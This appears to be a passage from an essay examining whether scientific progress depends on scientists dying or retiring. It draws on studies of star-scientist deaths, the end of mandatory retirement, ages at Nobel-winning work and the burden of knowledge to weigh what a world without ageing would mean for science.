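Young researchers have a clearer advantage in studies of everyday research. Packalen and Bhattacharya (2019), in *Age and the Trying Out of New Ideas*, analysed the text of 20 million biomedical articles and found that younger researchers' papers were more likely to build on new ideas. Papers with a young first author and a more experienced last author were especially likely to do so. Cheng and Weinberg (2024), in *Old and Connected versus Young and Creative*, also found that young scientists are more open to adopting others' new ideas. In their simulations, the ageing of people who produce important ideas had about as large an effect as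 the ageing of people who might adopt them.

These results fit Messeri's account better than they first seem to. Most new ideas in biomedicine are techniques, substances or concepts that nobody considers heretical, so a young scientist risks little by using them. But the results also suggest a loss that studies of scientific revolutions miss. A researcher can accept that a new idea is correct and still never use it, so a society of old scientists might agree about everything important while trying fewer new ideas.

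### Heat and atoms

Planck's own dispute over heat began badly. *Water ascent in trees and lianas*, a botanical article that discusses his remark, quotes his recollection that his 1879 dissertation made no impression at all on physicists. Hermann von Helmholtz had apparently not read it. But Helmholtz, who was nearly 60, soon recognised the importance of the same line of thought in the work of Rudolf Clausius and J. Willard Gibbs, and wrote to Gibbs to acknowledge it.

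By Messeri's chronology, physicists universally accepted Planck's view of heat conduction little more than ten years after his first failed attempts to persuade them. The two sides did not divide by age. Ostwald, a leading opponent, was only five years older than Planck, while Boltzmann, who did most to win the argument, was 14 years older.

The wider dispute, over whether atoms exist, lasted longer. By the middle of the nineteenth century a growing number of physicists and chemists accepted that they do, and the Einstein Papers Project notes that different methods of estimating the size of molecules gave surprisingly similar answers. The kinetic theory, which explains heat as the motion of molecules, did well from 1860 until at least 1885, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Atomism from the 17th to the 20th Century* recounts, but it ran into difficulties. Thermodynamics explained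 a great deal without relying on atoms. Ostwald thought it sounder to build physics on measurable energy than on particles nobody could see, and he clashed with Boltzmann over this at a meeting in Lübeck in 1895. Mach and the French physicist Pierre Duhem also rejected atoms.

The evidence then changed. Under a microscope, tiny particles suspended in a liquid jitter, a movement called Brownian motion. In 1905 Albert Einstein calculated how far such particles should wander if molecules were constantly knocking into them. Jean Perrin published the first of his experimental tests in 1908. He began by measuring how the particles spread out at different heights in the liquid, since molecular collisions should make them thin out towards the top, as air does with altitude. The Einstein Papers Project describes his precision as unmatched until then, and he went on to confirm almost all of Einstein's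 predictions.

Ostwald accepted the existence of atoms in 1909, in his mid-fifties. Guttmann (2009), in *Subjectivism and the Ergodic Approach*, quotes his admission that there was now "experimental proof of the discrete or granular nature of matter". Ostwald credited J. J. Thomson's counting of charged gas particles as well as Perrin's work. In a longer version of the passage, printed by Lex Books, he added that the atomic hypothesis now belonged in an introductory textbook. His readers would therefore learn about atoms because an opponent had changed his mind, not because he had died.

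The historian of science Jürgen Renn writes that Perrin's results helped to convert other sceptics, who were still numerous. Einstein later named both Ostwald and Mach among the people convinced by Brownian motion and by Planck's estimate of the size of molecules, in a statement reproduced by the Einstein Papers Project. Historians disagree about whether Mach ever really changed his mind. The most important death in the dispute was that of Boltzmann, whose side won. He killed himself in 1906, two years before Perrin's first results.

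Perrin's book *Les Atomes* (1913) ended what the historian of chemistry Gary Patterson calls a century-long controversy. The argument outlasted several generations of scientists and continued until someone found a way to test the claim. Turnover may still have helped bring about the test, since Einstein was 26 in 1905, but in that case it aided discovery rather than acceptance.

### How much of the change deaths can explain

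If careers last 40 years, about 2.5% of scientists are replaced each year, so turnover can raise support for a new theory by at most 2.5 percentage points a year, even if everyone who leaves opposes it and every newcomer supports it. The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier estimates that plate tectonics took a dozen years to go from speculation to textbook example, and he considers Priestley's lifelong resistance to oxygen very much an exception. Clerestory's *Walking the Planck* (2020) cites the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi, who estimated that quantum theory took 11 years to gain final acceptance.

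| Change | Years to wide acceptance | Most of the field that turnover could replace |
|---|---|---|
| Plate tectonics, from the new data of the 1960s | Under 5 | 12.5% |
| Evolution of species, in Britain | 10 | 25% |
| Quantum theory | 11 | 28% |
| Plate tectonics, from speculation to textbooks | 12 | 30% |

Since most of each field changed its view, persuasion must have done most of the work in all four cases.

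We can also use these times to estimate the conversion rate *k* in the earlier model of holdouts. Suppose that nobody accepts a theory at the start and four-fifths of the field accepts it at the end. Holdouts then convert at about 13% a year if the change takes ten years, as for evolution, and about 30% a year if it takes five, as for plate tectonics. If people without ageing converted at the same rates, ending ageing would delay such changes only slightly, from ten years to 12 for evolution and from five to about five and a half for plate tectonics.

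The slow cases do not support Planck's principle either. Natural selection, continental drift and atomic theory each took longer than a scientist's career to win acceptance. Opponents died in that time, but the opponents' successors often kept the same doubts until new evidence arrived. If most changes happen through persuasion within a few decades, and the slower ones depend on new evidence, then deaths are not the main reason that accepted theories won.

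A few people never convert, whatever the evidence. Besides Priestley, the zoologist Louis Agassiz rejected evolution all his life, and the geophysicist Harold Jeffreys rejected continental drift. Death removes such people within a few decades today, but without ageing half of them would still be alive centuries later. A few such holdouts would matter little unless they ran the main laboratories.

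### What the historical record leaves out

These studies all start from theories that were eventually accepted. If powerful old scientists suppressed a good theory for good, it would not appear in any study of acceptance, and historians might now list it among the mistakes. A study that ended in 1960 would have missed plate tectonics. The record therefore makes scientists look more open-minded than they were, though nobody knows by how much.

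These studies also leave some people out. Scientists who published nothing about evolution have no recorded date of conversion, and Messeri's sample includes only people with active careers. It would omit a young geologist who argued for drift in the 1940s and failed to find a job. Such omissions could partly explain why the early converts he found were so senior.

Messeri had data on eminence and research interests, so he could control for some of the factors that vary with age. But none of these studies could separate the effects of an aging brain from those of a long career, and none included scientists who had worked for more than several decades. We can't infer from a conversion rate of 13% a year among people aged 30 to 80 what the rate would be among people who had held a belief for 300 years.

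The most serious gap is that every field in these studies kept receiving newcomers while opinion was changing. Some of the persuasion may depend on them, for example if professors reconsider a theory when their best students start using it. The British chemists McCann studied come closest to a test, but their field was only somewhat older than its French counterpart. A field the size of Messeri's sample, with 96 scientists, takes in two or three newcomers a year today. If only death ended careers, at a rate of 1 in 1,000 a year, it would take in one about every ten years, and a change as fast as the acceptance of plate tectonics could easily be over before anyone new joined.

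## What happens when leading scientists die, leave or need not retire

Economists have used the deaths of scientists and inventors, and the Nazi dismissals of 1933, to measure what research gains and loses when people leave it. An early death is a natural experiment, close to removing a scientist at random, because it usually has little to do with how the field is doing. Economists can then compare that field with a similar one that kept its leading scientists. The end of compulsory retirement in American universities is the reverse case, because it let people stay who would otherwise have had to leave.

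### Fields that lose their star

In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, the economists Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) began with 12,935 eminent life scientists, about 5% of the profession. Scientists counted as eminent if they had exceptional funding, citations or patents, belonged to a national academy, or had won certain competitive awards. Of these, 452 died between 1975 and 2003 while still publishing or holding grants. Their median age at death was 61. On average they had published 138 papers and received $16.6 million from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research.

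The economists then had to define each star's field. They used PubMed, an online index of biomedical articles, because they wanted to study how citations and co-authorship changed and so could not use either to define the fields. PubMed finds articles on similar subjects by comparing titles, abstracts and the keywords that professional indexers assign. The team took every article from the last five years of a star's life that listed the star as last author, the position that life scientists reserve for the head of the laboratory. Each of these articles, together with those PubMed listed as related to it, made up one small field.

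The yeast geneticist Ira Herskowitz, for example, was last author on 12 articles in the five years before he died in 2003, so he had 12 fields. One was built from an article on how budding yeast forms spores, for which PubMed lists 72 related articles. The 452 stars had 3,076 fields in total. The fields were narrow, and two fields of the same star shared only 6% of their articles on average.

For comparison, the team looked in the same journal and year for articles headed by a star who was still alive. Each match had to have a similar number of authors and citations, and its star had to be within five years of the dead star's age. Herskowitz's article appeared in *Science* in 1998 and had ten matches, including one on the hepatitis C virus by the biophysicist Alan Perelson. The matching gave 31,142 comparison fields. Until the deaths, publishing in these fields had followed much the same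 trend as in the fields of the stars who died. Any later gap between the two groups is the estimated effect of losing the star.

After a star scientist died, their former co-authors published 20.7% fewer papers in the field, while everyone else published 8.6% more. NIH grants followed the same pattern, falling by 23% for the co-authors and rising by 12% for everyone else. Both effects grew over the years.

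Collaborators had written only about 11% of the papers, so the large percentage fall in their output amounts to few articles. In a field of 100 papers, collaborators would publish about two fewer and everyone else nearly eight more. The estimated net gain is 5.2%, but the margin of error includes no change.

These counts also leave out the star's own papers. Based on the figures in the online appendix, the star had been an author of 15% of the papers in the average field. If the star would have kept contributing at that rate, the loss of those papers outweighed the 5.2% gain in the other 85%, so the field as a whole published less after the death.

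The case for a benefit therefore rests on quality. Azoulay and colleagues sorted the papers of non-collaborators by how often later work cited them, compared with all biomedical papers of the same year. In the appendix they did the same separately for deaths after a long illness and for sudden deaths:

| Citation rank of the paper | All deaths | Expected deaths | Sudden deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
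| All papers | +9% | +14% | +3% |
| Bottom quarter | −3% | +4% | −10% |
| Second quarter | +1% | +9% | −7% |
| Third quarter | +3% | +10% | −4% |
| Top 25% to top 5% | +13% | +16% | +9% |
| Top 5% to top 1% | +26% | +24% | +28% |
| Top 1% | +38% | +40% | +36% |

Sudden deaths give a cleaner test, because a star who knows that death is near can arrange the succession. After sudden deaths the number of papers rose by only 3%, which could easily be chance. The increase in highly cited papers, however, was about the same after sudden and expected deaths. Up to the star's death, non-collaborators had produced only about 1.3 papers in the top 1% in the average field, so the increase is large as a percentage but small in number. Some of the extra citations may also come from readers in the entrants' old fields, who would notice their work wherever they published it.

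The new papers addressed the field's central questions but drew on other sources. Papers that cited nothing from within the field increased by 14%, while papers that cited some of it did not increase. Papers that did not cite the star's work increased by 16%, twice as much as papers that did, and the growth came from work that built on recent research. But the newcomers did not overturn what the field believed. The team also used the disruption index, which is high when later papers cite a paper without citing the work it built on, and found that neither the most disruptive papers nor the least disruptive became more common.

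### Who moved in, and what had kept them out

Most of the growth came from scientists who had published little or nothing in the field while the star was alive, not from the star's established competitors. Kuhn said innovators are often new to their field, as these scientists were, but few of them were new to science. Only about 1% of the papers in these fields came from people publishing for the first time, and the estimated rise in such papers is too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

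When star scientists died, scientists from neighbouring fields filled the places they left. Even a society with few births would have such scientists, so this study is mainly evidence about the effect of vacated places rather than the arrival of young people.

The stars had seldom used formal power to keep people out. In the five years before they died, only three of the 452 sat on the panels that judge NIH grant applications, and another three edited journals. Azoulay and colleagues conclude that outsiders stayed away because they did not want to compete with such an eminent scientist. In support, they find that papers by non-collaborators rose by 18% in the fields of the better-funded half of the stars and by only 1% in the fields of the rest. In the appendix they also find a larger rise where the star had been working with more recent ideas than others in the field, which is the opposite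 of what we would expect if outsiders had been waiting to correct an outdated orthodoxy.

Some fields stayed closed even after the death. Among the more highly cited half of the stars, the team found signs of three barriers:

- **Intellectual.** Papers by non-collaborators rose by 22% in fields whose articles covered a loose range of topics, but by 7% where the articles were closely similar.
- **Social.** The rise was 14% in loosely connected fields and 7% in cliquish ones, where a scientist's co-authors also tended to write with each other.
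- **Resources.** The rise was 19% where the star's collaborators held a small share of the field's NIH money and 9% where they held a large one. When more of the collaborators sat on NIH panels, there was no rise at all.

These are only correlations, and many of the differences could be due to chance. They also do not hold for the less cited half of the stars, where most of the same comparisons in the appendix point in the opposite direction. Azoulay and colleagues set that half aside because hardly anyone entered those fields anyway, but the barriers remain a plausible but unestablished explanation.

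The most direct evidence on ageing is also in the appendix, where Azoulay and colleagues split the stars by age. Papers by non-collaborators rose by 11% after the death of a star younger than 61. After the death of an older star, they rose by 1%, which is indistinguishable from zero. If old scientists were the main obstacle, their deaths should have led to the larger increase.

There are two obvious explanations. Older stars may have slowed down, so that rivals no longer feared them, or outsiders may have moved in early because they expected the star to retire soon. In either case, ageing opened up the field before the star died. A 300-year-old scientist with a young brain and no plans to leave would be more like the younger stars, whose deaths did make a difference.

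All of this evidence comes from the life sciences, where a newcomer to a topic can often start with a modest laboratory. In fields that depend on a few very expensive machines, the people who control access to them probably choose the successors.

### What collaborators and departments lose

In an earlier study, *Superstar Extinction* (2008), Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang followed 5,267 co-authors of 112 star scientists who had died suddenly, and matched nearly all of them with similar co-authors of stars who lived. After the deaths, the co-authors' output, weighted by how often other papers cite the journals they published in, fell by 5% to 8% and did not recover.

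The decline took three or four years to become clear, which is roughly how long an NIH grant lasts and perhaps how long it takes to use up a star's last ideas. Interrupted projects cannot explain most of it, because the average co-author had not published with the star for nine years. The team also tested whether the decline came from losing a patron. It was no larger for co-authors of stars with ties to NIH panels, or for the stars' former trainees. It was larger for co-authors whose topics were most similar to the star's, and for co-authors of the most cited stars. The team infers that the stars had mainly supplied ideas rather than favours, although it could not rule out every kind of favour, such as a word with a journal editor.

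The 20.7% fall in collaborators' output in the later study counts only papers in the star's own field. Their total output fell less in the earlier study, which suggests that they moved part of their work elsewhere, though the two studies used different samples and measures. The 2019 study in effect tested the team's guess, which MIT News quoted in 2008, that as one circle of scientists shrinks after a star's death, another might grow to take its place.

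Inventors suffer a similar loss when a co-inventor dies. *Team-Specific Capital and Innovation* (Jaravel, Petkova and Bell, 2018) linked tax and patent records for American inventors from 1996 to 2012. A 2015 draft put the number of premature deaths studied at 4,714. Eight years after such a death, the surviving co-inventors earned 4% less and had 15% fewer patents, weighted by citations. The loss came from close-knit teams, and the researchers attribute it largely to partnerships becoming more valuable the longer they last.

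If that continued, partnerships lasting a century would be a large gain from ending ageing. Nobody knows whether it would continue, since no partnership has lasted that long. And if the social barrier is real, close-knit groups like these also discourage outsiders from entering a field.

When the Nazi government dismissed scientists, most of them Jewish, it removed them from research without killing them, at least at first. *Peer effects in science* (Waldinger, 2012) uses records of the physicists, chemists and mathematicians at German universities from 1925 to 1938 to compare scientists whose departments lost colleagues with those whose departments did not. Losing local colleagues, even very distinguished ones, did not lower the output of those who remained. Losing a co-author did lower a scientist's productivity, by about 13% in physics and 16.5% in chemistry according to an earlier version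 of the paper.

Whole departments did suffer, because they lost the dismissed scientists' own work and later struggled to replace them. Waldinger (2016), in *Bombs, Brains, and Science*, compared these losses with the damage from Allied bombing. Losing 10% of its scientists lowered a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations (a measure of how much departments typically differ from one another), four times the effect of losing 10% of its buildings and equipment. The bombed departments had recovered by 1961, but those that had lost scientists were still behind in 1980. Losing star scientists did the most harm, because stars attract other good scientists.

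Waldinger's results are compatible with the star-death study, because a department that loses its star may hire weaker people for decades while the star's field gains from outsiders at other universities. Many of the dismissed scientists also continued their research abroad, so the departments lost more than science as a whole did.

These studies probably overstate the losses that ending ageing would prevent. A scientist who dies at 57 or is dismissed by decree has no time to hand over work, whereas a professor who retires at 68 can finish projects, pass on a laboratory and answer questions afterwards. Ending ageing would mostly prevent these more gradual losses.

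### When professors no longer have to retire

Early deaths show what happens when scientists leave too soon. The best natural experiment on what happens when they stay longer is a change in American law. Congress banned compulsory retirement for most workers in 1986 but let universities keep retiring tenured professors at 70 until the end of 1993. From 1994, professors could stay as long as they liked.

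When mandatory retirement ended, many professors kept working. *Did the Elimination of Mandatory Retirement Affect Faculty Retirement?* (Ashenfelter and Card, 2002) used payroll and pension records from 104 colleges and universities. Before the change, fewer than one in ten professors aged 70 were still teaching two years later, compared with about half afterwards.

A university with a fixed number of posts can hire only when somebody leaves, so we can roughly estimate how ending mandatory retirement would affect hiring. Suppose the university has 1,000 professors, all appointed at 35 and required to retire at 70. It hires 1,000/35, or about 29, people a year. Then the requirement ends, and half of the professors stay until 74. For the first four years only half as many leave, and the university hires about 14 people a year. Hiring then recovers, and its long-run average is 1,000/37, or about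 27, people a year.

Lengthening the average career by only two years therefore reduces openings by about 5% in the long run, but halves them for four years. Most of the harm falls on people who finish their training in those years. In an ageless society where nobody retired, the same university would hire about one person a year.

But half of the 70-year-olds still left within two years, although they did not have to. Some of their reasons, such as poor health, would disappear if ageing ended, but others, such as boredom or a wish to do something else, would not. Even a low rate of voluntary departure would greatly increase hiring. If 3% of ageless professors chose to leave each year, in addition to the 0.1% who died, the average career would last 32 years, and the university would hire 31 people a year. If 1% left, it would hire 11.

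Most of the people hired would be moving from other work, much like the scientists who entered fields after leading scientists there died. It is hard to predict whether ageless professors would give up secure posts this often. Tenure protects people who stay, and a professor who left would have to compete for a new post with people who had held theirs for a century.

### From one death to a world without ageing

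Extra papers in one field may mean fewer in another, so the 8.6% rise in outside work after a star's death doesn't show that every field would lose that much if stars stopped dying. Azoulay and colleagues therefore examined the total output of scientists who worked on similar topics to a star but had never collaborated with them. After the star's death, these scientists published no more papers and won no more grants than before. The team concludes that the deaths changed the direction of research but not its amount.

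This check leaves out most of the people who matter, because it covers only scientists who had already published in the star's field before the death. Including those who arrived afterwards would have biased the comparison. We therefore have no direct evidence of how much the entrants cut back elsewhere, though it would be surprising if they had simply worked longer hours. We also don't know how good the papers they gave up would have been. If those papers would have been ordinary, the move was a gain for science even if the total number of papers stayed the same.

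Deaths like these are also already rare. Over 29 years, 452 of 12,935 stars died in mid-career, or about one in 830 each year. The true rate was higher, perhaps twice as high, because many of them were not active for the whole period. Even so, it is not far from the rate of 1 in 1,000 assumed here for an ageless society. Ending ageing would prevent some mid-career deaths, but it would mainly remove the ordinary end of a career. The nearest equivalent in the study is the death of a star aged 61 or over, which made no measurable difference.

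Suppose, though, that every departure opened a field as much as the average star's death did. If careers last 35 years and the effect lasts ten, 10/35, or 29%, of fields have recently lost their star at any moment. Without departures, non-collaborators would publish about 2.4% fewer papers across all these fields and about a tenth fewer of the papers in the top 1%. If the effect lasted 20 years, the losses would be about 5% and 18%. These losses are serious, but far smaller than the complete halt that the Great Filter argument requires.

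The estimate comes from deaths that each freed a place in one narrow field while thousands of other stars stayed where they were. Scientists from other fields could move in because there were few such openings at any time. If many stars left at once, their fields would compete for the same entrants, and each would gain less. Ending departures would then do less harm than the estimate suggests.

However, immortality would change every field at once. Today a young researcher can wait, knowing that even the most powerful scientist will be gone in a few decades. Studies of individual deaths can't measure the effect of losing that expectation, because every field shares it, including those used for comparison. An ageless star scientist would also have centuries to collect citations, money and former students, and the study found that the most eminent stars kept the most people out of their fields.

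In the discussion *Do Long-Lived Scientists Hold Back Their Disciplines?*, several participants reply that gatekeeping can end without a death. One proposes that a funding agency identify fields that a star controls, either from citation patterns or by talking to scientists, and offer large, long-term grants for work in those fields to anyone except the star and the star's collaborators. The participant calls this confrontational and expects that some stars would try to block the newcomers' papers, but points out that agencies could try it well before anyone extends lives. Another comment suggests cheaper training and experiments, and gives programming as an example of work that people can do without an eminent person's approval.

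Azoulay similarly told Inside Higher Ed that stars may "overstay their welcome" and that funders and journals should create more ways into a field. The 2015 working paper ended its summary by claiming that stars hold on to their position "a bit too long". The published version more cautiously calls the consequences for society ambiguous. Gatekeeping may help a young field by giving it shared methods to build on, and the prospect of shaping a field may encourage scientists to take risks early in their careers.

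The findings on barriers suggest that reserved grants would help outsiders more directly than term limits or a retirement age. Term limits on grant panels and editorships would have directly affected only six of the 452 stars, though they might have weakened the control of the collaborators who outlived them. Crawford's retirement age for influential positions would have the same limitation, because most of these stars were influential without holding such a position. Reserved grants would pay outsiders to enter a field while its star is still there. They would not remove the fear of competing with a formidable rival, but they would make it easier to try.

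## The age at which discoveries are made

Losing a star scientist opens a field to others, but how much science loses depends on what the star would still have discovered. Scientists make most great discoveries after thirty, although the physicist Paul Dirac, who won a Nobel Prize for work he did at 26, joked in verse that a physicist past that age was "better dead than living still". Over the twentieth century, the age at which scientists made great discoveries rose.

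### Nobel prizewinners and great inventors

The economist Benjamin Jones (2008), in *Age and Great Invention*, collected the ages at which 20th-century Nobel prizewinners in physics, chemistry, medicine and economics did their winning research. He added 286 inventors from two almanacs of technology. People aged 26 or younger made 7% of these advances, people in their thirties 42%, people in their forties 30%, and people over 50 about 14%. The prizewinners and inventors had almost the same age distribution, though few people were in both groups.

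The average age rose by about six years over the century, or about eight once Jones allowed for differences between fields and countries of birth. Part of the rise could simply reflect an older population, since a country with more 50-year-olds will have more 50-year-old discoverers. To separate the two effects, Jones wrote the share of discoveries that people of age *a* make as

*p<sub>a</sub>x<sub>a</sub>* / Σ<sub>*j*</sub> *p<sub>j</sub>x<sub>j</sub>*,

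where *p<sub>a</sub>* is the share of the population aged *a* and *x<sub>a</sub>* is the average person's potential for discovery at that age. Census records supplied *p* for the United States, so he could estimate *x* for American innovators.

Jones found that the ageing population explained about 40% of the rise. The rest came from a change in innovators' potential at different ages, all of it at the start of careers. Innovators typically began active research at about 23 in 1900 and at about 31 in 2000, and their peak moved from around 30 to nearly 40. Their potential after middle age hardly changed, so they did not make up for the later start. Jones estimates that this cut a typical innovator's lifetime potential by 30%. Over the same century, the average research worker's contribution to productivity growth fell by about 70%, and shorter creative lives could explain nearly half of that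 fall.

Jones and Weinberg (2011), in *Age Dynamics in Scientific Creativity*, studied 525 laureates in physics, chemistry and medicine. Date explained about five times as much of the variation in age as field did, although neither explained most of it. Bjørk (2019), in *The age at which Nobel Prize research is conducted*, averaged each laureate's age over all their papers cited in the Nobel Foundation's scientific background documents, which date from 1995 onwards, rather than choosing one key paper for each laureate.

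| Average age at prize-winning work | Work before 1905 | Work after 1985 | All laureates to 2008 | Bjørk's recent laureates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | 36.9 | 50.3 | 37.2 | 42.0 |
| Chemistry | 36.1 | 46.3 | 40.2 | 46.5 |
| Medicine | 37.6 | 45.0 | 39.9 | 45.1 |

Physicists are the oldest group in one of the recent columns and the youngest in the other. Their figure of 50.3 is uncertain by several years because few physicists had won by 2008 for work done after 1985. The 2008 cut-off may also have favoured older discoverers, because a committee has less time to honour them. Many of Bjørk's laureates did their work before 1985, since they waited 22 years on average for the prize. In both columns, the typical laureate made the discovery in their forties, well beyond Dirac's limit. Bjørk's economists averaged 43.9.

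### When a field is remade

In physics, the age at which people did prize-winning work fell before it rose. The share of this work done by physicists aged 30 or under rose to a peak of 31% in 1923, and the share done by those aged 40 or under peaked at 78% in 1934. Both shares then fell, and by 2000 people aged 40 or under did only 19% of prize-winning work in physics. The peak in young physicists' work coincided with the creation of quantum mechanics. Werner Heisenberg was 23 when he devised his version of the theory in 1925, and Wolfgang Pauli and Dirac did their prize-winning work at 25 and 26.

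Jones and Weinberg connect the dip in age to two changes. Physics became more theoretical, and theorists in their data made their discoveries 4.4 years earlier than experimenters. Much of the older knowledge became less useful. Heisenberg, for example, nearly failed his doctoral examination at 21 because he knew little about classical electromagnetism, and within four years he had made two of the century's main contributions to physics. The most-cited physics papers of the period also drew on more recent work than papers in other sciences did.

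Jones and Weinberg followed individual physicists over time and found that established researchers also began to cite newer work, most strongly around 1920. This supports the historical evidence that scientists can move to a new framework in mid-career. It also suggests that the young did well in the 1920s partly because there was less to learn, which could help a healthy 300-year-old too. However, as Jones and Weinberg acknowledge, their study shows only that these changes happened together, and chemistry and medicine show nothing like the dip in physics.

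Deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, transformed artificial intelligence research in the 2010s. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025) examines whether ageing explains declines in the output and impact of scientists who worked through that change. Impact fell with career age, but the link was negligibly weak, and older scientists published more. These are group averages, so they do not show who made the breakthroughs.

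### The burden of knowledge

Jones attributes the later start of careers to the burden of knowledge. A factory can change owners in a day, but a person's knowledge is lost when they die, and every newcomer has to learn it again. If one generation needs to know A, B and C to discover D, the next may need A, B, C and D to discover E.

Newcomers can respond by studying for longer or by learning about a narrower subject. Jones writes the time spent in training as

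*E* = *bD*,

where *D* is the distance to the edge of knowledge and *b* is the breadth of the researcher's expertise. Longer training alone would not prove that *D* had grown, because people might be studying more widely. But if *E* rises while *b* falls, *D* must have risen. Narrower experts then need each other. Ted Hoff had the idea for the microprocessor and developed it with Stan Mazor, but neither knew how to turn the design into a working chip. They needed Federico Faggin, who did.

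The world wars provide some evidence that training delays discovery. Laureates who were between their first and final degrees when either war broke out finished their doctorates about two years later than others. Those affected by the Second World War also made their discoveries two to three years later, although the First World War had little such effect. If creativity depended only on age, interrupting their training would not have delayed their discoveries.

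Jones found the same pattern among ordinary inventors. *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"* (2008) uses 2.1 million American patents granted between 1975 and 1999 and traces the ages of about 56,000 inventors. The age at first patent rose by about two-thirds of a year per decade. Inventors working alone became about 6% less likely each decade to switch fields between patents. The average team grew from 1.73 to 2.33 people. *Large Teams Overshadow Individual Recognition* (2025) reports that the average number of authors on Nobel-winning papers also rose, from 1.5 in the early 1900s to 4.5 by 2016.

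In 31 of 36 fields, inventors obtained their first patent at about age 29, although people might be expected to start later in fields with more to learn. Jones explains this by career choice. If drug research demanded more years of study than toy design for the same reward, people would avoid it until the reward rose for those who remained. In his model, these choices even out the amount of training across fields, and people in fields with more to learn specialise more instead. Drug patents had an average of 2.91 inventors, compared with 1.41 for amusement devices.

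### Would longer lives lighten it?

The burden of knowledge is one of the better reasons to expect science to gain from an end to ageing. In Jones's account, a scientist who wants to discover as much as possible should study until another year would no longer repay the research time it uses up. If ability stays constant and *f*(*E*) is yearly output after *E* years of training, that point comes when

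*f*′(*E*)/*f*(*E*) = 1/*R*,

where *R* is the number of working years left. With 35 years left, an extra year of study has to raise later output by about 2.9%. With 1,000 years left on average, 0.1% is enough. Scientists who discount future output by 3% a year would need 4.6% and 3.1% respectively, so the advantage of a long life shrinks a great deal, but some of it remains.

Mortal scientists may also run out of time. If the starting age keeps rising by eight years a century and people still retire at 65, then in about 425 years they would retire on the day they finished training. Long before then they would presumably specialise further, and teams would have to grow to make up for it. Someone who never aged could learn each century's additions as they appeared, which would take about eight years in every hundred. Ageless newcomers would have to train for longer, but they would have centuries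 left afterwards. On this view, ageing would eventually bring science to a halt.

That argument assumes that old knowledge keeps its value. In Jones's model, ideas accumulate and never become obsolete, and people choose their expertise once, at birth. But old knowledge can lose its value, as Heisenberg's examination shows. A physicist with 200 years of classical training would have had more to set aside in 1925 than Heisenberg did, and might have been much less willing to set it aside.

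People disagree about how often knowledge becomes obsolete. The online essay *against the burden of knowledge* rejects Jones's idea, but a commenter replies that people still study Newton's mechanics after Einstein, and that anyone proposing a new theory must know the old one well enough to explain why the new one is better. If the commenter is right, scientific revolutions save later students more study than they save the scientists who make them. Jones infers from the steady rise in age that such revolutions are rare.

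Most of the scientists who entered the field of a star scientist who had died came from neighbouring fields, and the burden of knowledge makes such moves harder by pushing scientists to specialise. *The Longevity of Innovation* (Lin, Risha and colleagues, 2026) used 49 million publications from 1900 to 2020 and found that the number of fields a scientist has worked in grows roughly as *N<sup>β</sup>*, where *N* is the number of papers they have published. The exponent *β*, which measures how readily a scientist moves between fields, was 0.72 for Herbert Simon, who worked in psychology, economics, computer science and philosophy, and 0.23 for the specialist physicist Giovanni Abbiendi. If a career 25 times as long produced 25 times as many papers, someone like Simon would enter about ten times as many fields, but someone like Abbiendi only about twice as many.

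Generalists like Simon have become rarer in all ten disciplines that Lin and colleagues examined. The work that a scientist cited most often tended to date from early in their career, though less so for generalists. Most scientists may therefore not use a longer life to start again. But specialists publish more papers a year than generalists, so today's short careers may favor staying in one field, and longer careers could change that.

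In Jones's model, long-run productivity growth equals population growth multiplied by a constant, which is lower if the burden rises faster. The death rate is not in the formula, so ending ageing would change long-run growth only by changing how fast the population grows. If the population stopped growing, the percentage growth rate would fade towards zero whether or not people aged, although new ideas would keep arriving. This result comes from one model, and at a death rate of 1 in 1,000 it holds only if people also discount the future for other reasons.

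### The random-impact rule

Laureates are rare, so their ages at discovery may not be typical of other scientists. Sinatra, Wang and colleagues (2016), in *Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact*, studied 2,887 physicists who had published for at least 20 years and identified each one's most-cited paper, counting citations in the ten years after publication. That paper was equally likely to fall anywhere in the scientist's sequence of papers. The team calls this the random-impact rule and found that it also held in six other disciplines, including biology and economics.

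A scientist's most-cited paper did tend to appear within 20 years of their first publication. To find out why, the team shuffled the citation counts among each scientist's papers and left the number of papers per year unchanged. The timing of the most-cited paper followed the same pattern in the shuffled careers as in the real ones. Age mattered only because people published more papers at some ages than at others, so someone who publishes most when young will probably publish their most-cited paper then.

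The physicists in this sample published more papers per year as their careers went on, and the most successful almost tripled their yearly output. Hits dropped after 20 years partly because the sample included careers that lasted only a little longer than that. The study therefore gives little support to the idea that scientists peak early because they work harder when young. Its stronger result is that a paper's chance of being a hit did not depend on where it came in a physicist's sequence of papers.

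Sinatra and colleagues describe a paper's impact as *Q* × *p*, where *p* is the luck of the project and *Q* is the scientist's ability to take advantage of it. *Q* stayed stable throughout most careers. For 95% of the physicists with at least 50 papers, any difference in *Q* between the first and second halves of their work was no larger than chance would produce.

The team's two examples are Frank Wilczek, who won a Nobel Prize for the first paper he published, and John Fenn, who published his prize-winning work after Yale forced him to retire. If the rule extended to careers of 1,000 years, a paper by a 900-year-old would be as likely to become a classic as one by a beginner.

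Scientists might still have good and bad spells. Sinatra and colleagues found no build-up before a scientist's most-cited paper and no run of successes after it, though they allow that other measures might detect such patterns. Productivity does persist, however. According to Times Higher Education's *Late blooming in STEM careers 'almost never happens'*, the sociologist Marek Kwiek found that researchers in the top tenth for productivity early in their careers almost never fell to the bottom tenth. He thinks the first five to ten years largely settle how productive a researcher will be. This persistence may reflect ability, but early success also brings jobs and grants, which people in an ageless society could keep for centuries.

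Biomedical scientists show a less encouraging pattern. *Publish or Perish* (Yu, Marschke and colleagues, 2023) analysed 5.6 million articles published from 1980 to 2009. Citations per article rose and then fell with experience when all scientists were pooled, but fell from the beginning when each scientist was compared only with their own earlier work. Papers by the least experienced first authors received 19 more citations than those by the most experienced, a gap equal to 65% of the average. The pooled data hide the early decline because weaker scientists tend to stop publishing early, which leaves a larger share of able people in the more experienced group.

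Ohio State University's *Scientists hit their creative peak early in their careers* (2022) reports that citations per paper fall by one-half to two-thirds over a career. If the fall were steady and citations per paper then stayed at the late-career level for centuries, ageless scientists would do between half and two-thirds as well as today's average scientist. In the earlier comparison of an ageless society with ours, this would lower the break-even value of a newcomer from 46 years of ordinary work to between about four and 18.

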